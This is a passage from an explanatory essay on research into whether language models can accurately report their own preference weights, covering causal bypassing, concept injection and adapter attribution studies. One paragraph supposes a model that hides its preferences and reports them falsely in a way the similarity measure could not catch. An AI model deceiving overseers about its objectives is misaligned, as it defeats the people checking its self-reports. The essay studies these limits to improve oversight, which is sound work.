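3. In separate conversations, they showed the models pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice.
4. They compared the reported weights with the fitted ones.

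Reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For example, suppose a model chooses by Bourne's weights in the table but reports them as 40, 60, −40, −30 and 20. The reported weights correlate with the real ones at 0.54, but two have the wrong sign, and anyone who used them to predict the choice above would pick System B. The study's figure pools 500 weights, so some characters' reports would be better than this and others worse.

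Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had not seen correct reports for the characters they were tested on, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

The main control was to ask the original models, without this training, for the same reports. Their reports correlated with the trained models' fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not describing what most people want from a vacuum cleaner or repeating something from their earlier training. The trained models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their own choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

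Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new characters, relying on the models' existing ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on correct reports raised GPT-4o's correlation for these characters from 0.46 to 0.71. This is encouraging because nobody had planted these preferences, but common sense is a serious rival explanation. A model that chooses Valjean's cereal from general knowledge of what such a person would like could use the same knowledge to answer a question about weights, without any access to how it chose.

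### Two ways to learn the same answer

Suppose that training on Bourne's choices changes GPT-4o in two places. One change makes it favour noisy vacuum systems when it chooses for him, and the other makes it answer "noise: 80" when asked about his weights. The report would be accurate, but if researchers removed only the first change, the model would stop favouring noisy systems and still report a weight of 80.

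Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. An experimenter's intervention changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, but the intervention affects the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state. They count *Self-Interpretability*, which both had worked on, among the studies with this problem. The untrained-model control doesn't rule it out, because it shows only that the training produced the accurate reports. The training is then a shared cause of the choices and the reports in a broad sense, but judging the explanation depends on whether they also share a cause inside the trained network.

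If a model's preferences change or it faces an unfamiliar situation, a report that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate than one based on general knowledge. Morris and Plunkett describe a person who has read that people often judge by whatever comes easily to mind. This person may correctly say that they are doing so now, without having noticed it happening. That general knowledge will mislead them when they judge in some other way.

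The ideal test would change only the model's internal state and then check its report. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, came closer to this by adding activations for a concept to Claude's network and asking whether it detected an "injected thought". Claude sometimes did. Morris and Plunkett first thought that this avoided causal bypassing, since activations for a concept such as capital letters are unrelated to the idea of an injection. A reader then suggested that the added activations might make the model more likely to mention the concept, and therefore to answer "yes", since that answer let it do so. Lindsey changed the question so that the model could also name a concept after "no", and got similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

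Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection, that the model may only be detecting that something is odd. In their tests, three open models could not reliably tell strange prompts from changes to their activations. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. Their results suggest that a report can depend on an internal change without correctly identifying it.

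### A model that learned to choose before it could report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the shared cause inside the network. They repeated the training on characters' choices using open models from the Qwen3 family, whose internals they could examine. They kept each model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the layers. They never trained the models to report preferences.

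Their terms differ from the ones used so far. They call a self-report "faithful" if it matches the model's choices, which is what "accurate" means here. They call it "grounded" if it arises from the same process as the choices. A grounded report shares a cause with the behaviour, which is a reason to expect it to be faithful in the earlier sense.

In the largest model, which has 64 layers, accurate reports emerged well after good choices:

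| Checkpoint | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early checkpoint already chose much as the characters would, but when it answered at once, its reports were a poor guide to how it chose. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason first, its reports were comparatively accurate throughout training. Perhaps it could work out its preferences by imagining a few choices, although they did not test this.

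Smaller models also learned to choose well but never learned to report these preferences. Two of them tended to report preferences opposite to those their choices showed, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

The researchers switched off the adapter layer by layer, starting from either end of the network, to find where the two checkpoints stored the preferences. They recorded the layer at which half of the effect on choices or reports had appeared. This layer was five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint. They suspect that the original network already has some machinery for putting preferences into words, and that this machinery can use only preferences available early enough.

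They tested this idea by varying which layers of a model they trained. A 40-layer Qwen3 model reported its preferences poorly when they trained all its layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated or negatively related to the model's choices, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights. This is good evidence that the location of the learned preferences affects a model's ability to report them, but it doesn't yet show that choosing and reporting use the same preferences.

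A partial replication used Google's Gemma-4 models. Only the larger, 31-billion-parameter model learned to report accurately, and an accurate version of it also stored the preferences early. But accurate reports did not lag behind good choices as they had in Qwen3, so the delay may be specific to Qwen3 or its training.

### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

For a more direct test, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. For each pair, they added a small new adapter to the early checkpoint and another to the later one, and trained both on the choices of the same new character. Both models' choices matched the intended weights at 0.9 or higher. The accuracy of their reports was below 0.3 for the model built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the one built on the later checkpoint.

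They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributes to a model's output without switching off every component in turn. They turned the new adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part contributed to the resulting change. Doing this once for choosing and once for reporting gave two lists of numbers for each model, which they compared using cosine similarity:

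similarity = Σ (cᵢ × rᵢ) / ( √Σcᵢ² × √Σrᵢ² )

Here cᵢ is the contribution of component i to choosing and rᵢ is its contribution to reporting. If an adapter had two components that contributed 3 and 4 to choosing and 4 and 3 to reporting, the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If only the first component contributed to choosing and only the second to reporting, the similarity would be 0.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the poor ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 was the most important for both reporting and choosing. In the poor reporters, layer 38 was the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was for choosing.

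Attribution scores only estimate causal influence, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, kept the top few, set the rest to zero, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. For example, they could keep the matrices that mattered most for choosing and see whether the model still reported as before. The poor reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Even matrices chosen at random recovered more of the effect in the accurate reporters, which fits the idea that the two tasks share more of the adapter in those models.

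This is stronger evidence than the match between reports and choices, because it shows that some of the same learned weights affect both. But a matrix contains many numbers, and some might affect choices while others affect reports. A more precise intervention would reverse the preference for noise in the part that guides Bourne's choices, then check whether the reported weight for noise changes sign while the other four stay the same. If causal bypassing explains the report, the reported weight for noise should not change. Atkinson and colleagues did not try this.

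### Which reports could we trust?

The test separates groups of models better than individual ones. The accurate reporters' similarity scores averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 27 percent of accurate reporters would score below 0.18, and about 16 percent of poor reporters would score above it. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence that a report is accurate, but they do not treat a low score as strong evidence against it.

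The two groups also started from different checkpoints, one trained three times as long as the other, so they may differ in ways unrelated to reporting. To avoid this, the researchers compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, whose reports varied in accuracy. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197, with a confidence interval that nearly reached zero. That accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, so the similarity score would be little help in deciding which of a model's reports to believe.

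A model that reports its weights accurately but has a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", meaning that its report is right but does not come from the process that makes its choices. A stranger might likewise guess correctly why Larry went to the barber. We would have no reason to expect the model's next report to be right too.

A high score could also mislead, because a model that hides its preferences might still use them to work out what to deny. Choosing and reporting would then share components even though the report was false. Atkinson and colleagues point out that their measure works even if nobody understands the report. This is useful for reports in an unreadable format, but it also means the measure can't detect this kind of lie. Their models had no incentive to lie, so the experiments didn't test this possibility.

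The models may also have been reporting the characters' preferences rather than their own. The prompts ask a model to imagine that it is Prometheus choosing a hotel, or Jason Bourne choosing a vacuum system. A model could store the fact that Prometheus dislikes noise and use it both to choose for him and to describe him. The report and the choices would then share a cause, but that cause would be a belief about Prometheus rather than a preference of the model's own. Accurate reports about a hundred characters are therefore weak evidence on whether a model could report an objective that it pursues across all its work.

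The "actual" weights in these studies are fitted to choices, so, like the building manager's collision weight, they depend on assumptions about how the model chooses. These assumptions are safer for the trained weights, because the researchers trained the models on choices that followed a weighted sum and the fitted weights came out close to the intended ones. They are less safe for the models' existing ideas about characters such as Valjean. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 percent of the people in their studies combined all the attributes in a weighted sum, while the rest used shortcuts. If a model also uses shortcuts, its report could disagree with the fitted weights because the fit is wrong.

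### Knowing something that an observer doesn't

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a report isn't introspective just because the state it describes caused it. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The fever caused the reading, and the person can rely on the reading to say correctly that they have a fever, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues propose that an AI introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

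They illustrated this with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Earlier researchers had counted it as introspection when a model wrote a sentence and then correctly judged from it whether the setting was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write sentences that were factual, "crazy" or neither. The models nearly always said their temperature was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models shown the same prompt and sentence.

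Other experiments have had more success. Song and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could. Singh and colleagues reply that even privileged access would not amount to introspection in the strong sense. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would require evidence of a separate process that monitors the others, which behaviour alone can't provide.

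Researchers can investigate what produced a choice without settling what counts as introspection. A thermometer reading is a good guide to a fever because the fever caused it, and a model's report could be a good guide to its weights for the same reason, even if an outsider could learn the weights too. But Song and colleagues' standard matters when deciding whether a self-report is worth asking for. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from 16 single-letter choices and compared them with self-reports averaged over 24 longer answers. In that setting, an outsider can find the weights with less computation by watching the model choose. A self-report would be more valuable for an objective that rarely affects the model's choices, but then researchers would have few choices to check it against.
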